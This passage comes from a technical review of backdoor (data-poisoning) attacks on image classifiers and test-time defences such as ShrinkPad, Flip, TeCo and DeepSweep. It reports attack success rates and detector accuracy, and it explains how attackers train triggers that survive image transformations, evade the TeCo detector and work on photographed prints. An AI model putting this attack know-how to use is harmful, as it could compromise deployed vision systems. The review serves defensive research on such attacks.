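Ahlers and colleagues do not report ASR or clean accuracy with ShrinkPad running, so a low figure could mean either that the trigger survived or that the network could no longer classify the signs. The FTrojan result suggests that the trigger survived, because the FTrojan network still classified 91.7% of the shrunken, padded signs correctly. But the Blended network was a different one and may have been more sensitive to the transformation.

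The same attack could give very different results on different datasets. With the same network design, poisoned accuracy for the BadNets patch was 67.4% on CIFAR-10 and 27.1% on traffic signs, and BppAttack showed a similar gap. Ahlers and colleagues do not explain these differences. The Blind result on traffic signs is best ignored because that network never trained properly. Even without a defence, it gave 41.2% of triggered signs their true label.

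These figures are far less favourable than the early ones from Li and colleagues, who measured an ASR of only 1.5% for a patch under ShrinkPad-4. Miah and Bi also found that triggers often survived on CIFAR-10, with ASRs of 49.5% for the patch and 59.2% for WaNet, though their ShrinkPad set-up is doubtful.

ShrinkPad still compares well with some slower methods. It had higher poisoned accuracy than ZIP on 17 of the 21 networks and took 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, while ZIP, which uses a diffusion model, took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds.

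Ahlers and colleagues' method, FIRE, estimates how the trigger shifts the values inside the network and subtracts that shift. It improves with more triggered images. ShrinkPad was more accurate on 17 networks for the first triggered image, but by the tenth, FIRE was more accurate on 19. FIRE needs access to the network's internal values, a small set of clean images, and a separate detector to pick out suspicious inputs.

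### Whole-image triggers do not always survive

A trigger that covers the whole image doesn't necessarily survive being moved. In one experiment from their 2020 study, Li and colleagues used a universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger, a single noise-like pattern calculated to make a clean network misclassify almost any image it is added to. Flip reduced the ASR from 100% to 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34. ShrinkPad-4 reduced it to 12.4% and 6.2%. Neural Cleanse, which worked best against small patches, left the ASR at 100% on both networks.

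Qiu and colleagues found nearly the opposite with their L2 trigger, another faint calculated pattern. Its ASR was still 96.5% after Flip and 73.5% after ShrinkPad-4. As with their L0 pattern, the target was the label a clean network already gave the trigger, which may have made the trigger's position less important.

Results on medical images are similarly mixed. *BAPLe++* (2026) tested backdoors in models pretrained on medical images. Blurring and feature squeezing, which removes small differences in pixel values, did little to weaken the attack on the PanNuke and DigestPath datasets. On DigestPath, however, strong JPEG compression gave a lower ASR and higher clean accuracy than the paper's own defence. Pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with others nearby, severely reduced clean accuracy and sometimes raised the ASR.

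### Using uneven resistance to detect a trigger

If a trigger survives noise but not blur, adding noise won't stop it, but a defender who tries both can notice the difference. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built a detector called TeCo on this idea in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*.

Researchers first applied 15 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, artificial snow and fog, and JPEG compression, to whole test sets at five levels of severity. Most corruptions lowered accuracy on clean images at a fairly similar rate. On triggered images, the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed under some corruptions and collapsed under others.

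TeCo looks for this pattern in a single image. It applies each corruption *k* at increasing severity *n* and records the level at which the predicted label first changes:

$$L_k = \min\{\,n : f(D_k^n(x)) \neq f(x)\,\}$$

Here *f* gives the label and *Dₖⁿ* applies the corruption. If the label stays the same at all five levels, *Lₖ* is 6. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 values, and an image with a high score probably carries a trigger.

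As an invented example, suppose the predicted label of a clean frog image changes at level 3 under eight corruptions and at level 4 under the other seven. Its score is 0.5. A frog image with a trigger might keep the label "deer" at every level under eight corruptions but lose it at level 1 under the other seven, for a score of about 2.5. The method requires only predicted labels, so it works on a classifier behind a web service.

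Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is that a backdoored network has to recognise both objects and the trigger. A trigger is usually simple, so a corruption either destroys the features the network relies on or leaves them intact. An ordinary object has many kinds of texture and structure, so it degrades more gradually. They present this as a likely explanation and leave the theory to later work.

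TeCo averaged an AUROC of 0.943 over seven attacks, five datasets and four network designs. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector averaged about 0.85 in the same tests. TeCo's weakest result was 0.682, for the *BadNets* patch on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

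Detecting triggers required a variety of corruptions. With only one group, the average AUROC ranged from 0.536 to 0.780, and noise was the most useful group. Leaving noise out of the full set lowered the average to 0.771, while leaving out any other group kept it above 0.92. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that strong noise made a network misclassify most clean images but did not disable the patch trigger, so a corruption can be very useful for exposing triggers even if it doesn't remove them.

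TeCo's false alarms are a serious practical problem. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, it caught about 97% of triggered images but wrongly flagged 12% of clean ones, even with the best threshold for each attack. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 incoming images carried a trigger, TeCo would flag nearly all 10 along with about 1,200 clean images. Using a fixed threshold of 1 for every attack and dataset requires no clean images, but overall accuracy was then only about 79% on test sets with roughly equal numbers of clean and triggered images.

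TeCo also takes a lot of computation, with up to 75 extra classifications per image, though testing fewer levels of severity often reduced the AUROC only slightly. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.775, when the trigger moved each traffic sign to a different class instead of giving them all the same label.

Later studies found TeCo much less reliable. In November 2026 tests on vision transformers, Huang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.63, 0.51 and 0.89 for three attacks. Even in the best case, TeCo wrongly flagged 39.5% of clean images. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) adapted TeCo to object detectors, where its average AUROC was 0.578. A detector's prediction covers several objects, so a change in it is harder to interpret. TeCo did well on most of the transformers in its original tests, so the type of network alone doesn't explain the poor 2026 results.

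Liu and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade TeCo by making networks respond to corruption the same way with and without the trigger. For the *BadNets* patch, this lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to between 0.58 and 0.67 but badly damaged the attack. In one version the ASR fell from 95.0% to 30.0%, and in another clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 51.1%.

The paper concludes that evading the detector reduces the attack's performance, but the loss was small in one case. For SSBA, an attack with an invisible trigger that differs from image to image, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591 on CIFAR-10, while the ASR was still 91.7% and clean accuracy 89.8%. The same approach did not work on traffic signs or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

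### Attackers who prepare for Flip and ShrinkPad

For their enhanced attacks, Li and colleagues trained the networks on triggered images transformed by random flips and then ShrinkPad with up to four pixels of shrinking. The table gives the ASR of the enhanced attacks, with the ordinary versions in the last column for comparison.

| Trigger and network | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 | Ordinary attack, ShrinkPad-4 |
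|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch, VGG-19 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| *BadNets* patch, ResNet-34 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Faint patch, VGG-19 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% | 1.8% |
| Faint patch, ResNet-34 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 1.8% |
| Label-consistent, VGG-19 | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% | 3.7% |
| Label-consistent, ResNet-34 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 4.8% |

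Training on a range of placements teaches the network to recognise the trigger throughout that range, so the attacker does not need to know where ShrinkPad will put a particular image.

On VGG-19, ShrinkPad-2 even raised the ASR of the enhanced label-consistent attack, from 86.0% to 97.2%. The network had trained on transformed images, so a shrunken, padded test image may have resembled the training data more closely than an untouched one did.

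The label-consistent attack was the only one whose ASR fell without a defence, from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19 and from 98.7% to 96.4% on ResNet-34. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of poisoned images, 1,250 compared with about 12,500 for the *BadNets* patch. Shrinking by zero to four whole pixels allows 55 placements, or 110 with flips, so the network must learn many more versions of the trigger from a tenth as many images. This explanation is plausible, but the attack's faint trigger and correct labels could also contribute, and Li and colleagues did not test whether poisoning more images would restore the ASR.

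### Shrinking by more than the attacker expected

Li and colleagues then varied how much the defender shrank the image. When the attacker had prepared for shrinking of up to four pixels, the ASR stayed very high if the defender removed four or fewer, but dropped sharply beyond that. They conclude that the defender should shrink the image by more than the attacker prepared for.

The advice to shrink images beyond the attacker's limit is hard to follow because the defender does not know that limit. Shrinking a 32-pixel image by eight pixels leaves the picture covering only 56% of the frame, compared with 77% after a four-pixel shrink, and clean accuracy would probably fall. Li and colleagues report only the attack success rate for these larger shrinks, so their effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

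Raising the limit usually has fewer drawbacks for the attacker. Against ShrinkPad-4, the ASR of both patch attacks rose from near zero to almost 100% as the attacker's limit approached four pixels, and it stayed there at higher limits. Preparing for larger shrinks also hardly affected these attacks when there was no defence. However, the label-consistent attack's ASR fell when the limit exceeded four pixels. Allowing up to eight pixels would increase the number of placements from 55 to 285, which again suggests that 1,250 images are too few.

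This kind of mismatch could explain why enhanced attacks look weaker in some later tests. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the enhanced attack's ASR under ShrinkPad was well below 100% on both datasets. This would be consistent with Li and colleagues' experiment if ShrinkPad removed more pixels than the attacker had prepared for, but Chen and colleagues do not report the setting they used.

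### Photographs of printed images

Photographing an image also transforms it, because the camera's distance and angle change the size and position of everything in view. Li and colleagues therefore expected enhanced attacks to work on physical objects. They printed some CIFAR-10 test images with the *BadNets* patch and photographed them from near and far. They also photographed patched pictures unlike anything in the training set.

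The enhanced network labelled every published photograph "deer", while the ordinary backdoored network labelled each one correctly. In the shorter version of the study, Li and colleagues say this verifies the link between their enhancement and physical attacks.

Both versions of the study show only a handful of photographs and give no success rate, which is too little evidence to establish how reliably the attack works. Even if an attack worked on ten out of ten photographs, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. The photographs also do not systematically test lighting, blur or steep angles.

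Ordinary backdoors do not always fail in front of a camera either. Gu and colleagues' yellow Post-it note had already worked on a real stop sign in 2017, and a blue mug triggered a robot's backdoor even in heavily compressed images. The photographs still show that a network whose training simulated only flips and small shrinks can sometimes recognise its trigger under other changes.

### Choosing a transformation at random

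Qiu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about DeepSweep, their combination of fine-tuning and test-time transformations. They call preparing an attack against it "possible but difficult", because some of the transformations are random and the attacker cannot predict their exact effect. To make it harder, they suggest keeping several such combinations and picking one at random for each image. They did not test this, and none of their eight attacks was designed to resist transformations.

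Li and colleagues' results weaken the argument that randomness protects the defender. ShrinkPad-4 also places each image at a random position, and the enhanced patch still had an attack success rate of 100%. Not knowing how a particular image will be changed does not stop an attacker who can guess the range of possible changes.

Picking among several transformations adds less protection than it may seem. If the defender uses transformation *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the overall ASR is

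$$\text{ASR} = \sum_i p_i\,\text{ASR}_i \;\ge\; \min_i \text{ASR}_i$$

Choosing a transformation at random can never give a lower average ASR than always using the best one. For the ordinary label-consistent attack on ResNet-34, whose symmetrical trigger survives flipping, the ASR was 98.8% with Flip and 4.8% with ShrinkPad-4. Choosing between them with equal probability would give an average of 51.8%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger might accept this to avoid the risk of always using Flip. For the enhanced version of the attack, the ASR was 97.3% with Flip and 98.7% with ShrinkPad-4, so a random choice would still give an average of 98.0%.

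An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly also gets a new random transformation each time. With ShrinkPad-2, the ordinary patch still had an ASR of 14.9% on ResNet-34. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 80% of the time.

Randomness should help more when the defender's transformations cover a wider range than the attacker's. DeepSweep's random affine transformation goes well beyond the flips and four-pixel shrinks in Li and colleagues' training. An attacker could prepare for this wider range too, but would probably need more poisoned images. That is a much bigger obstacle for someone who can slip only a few images into a public dataset than for a firm that runs the whole training.

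Fine-tuning may be the stronger part of Qiu and colleagues' reply. Flip and ShrinkPad leave the attacker's network unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights. Fine-tuning also accounted for most of DeepSweep's improvement in the original tests. It is unclear whether it would remove a backdoor trained on the same distortions, since the network would already have been trained on distorted clean images like those used for fine-tuning.
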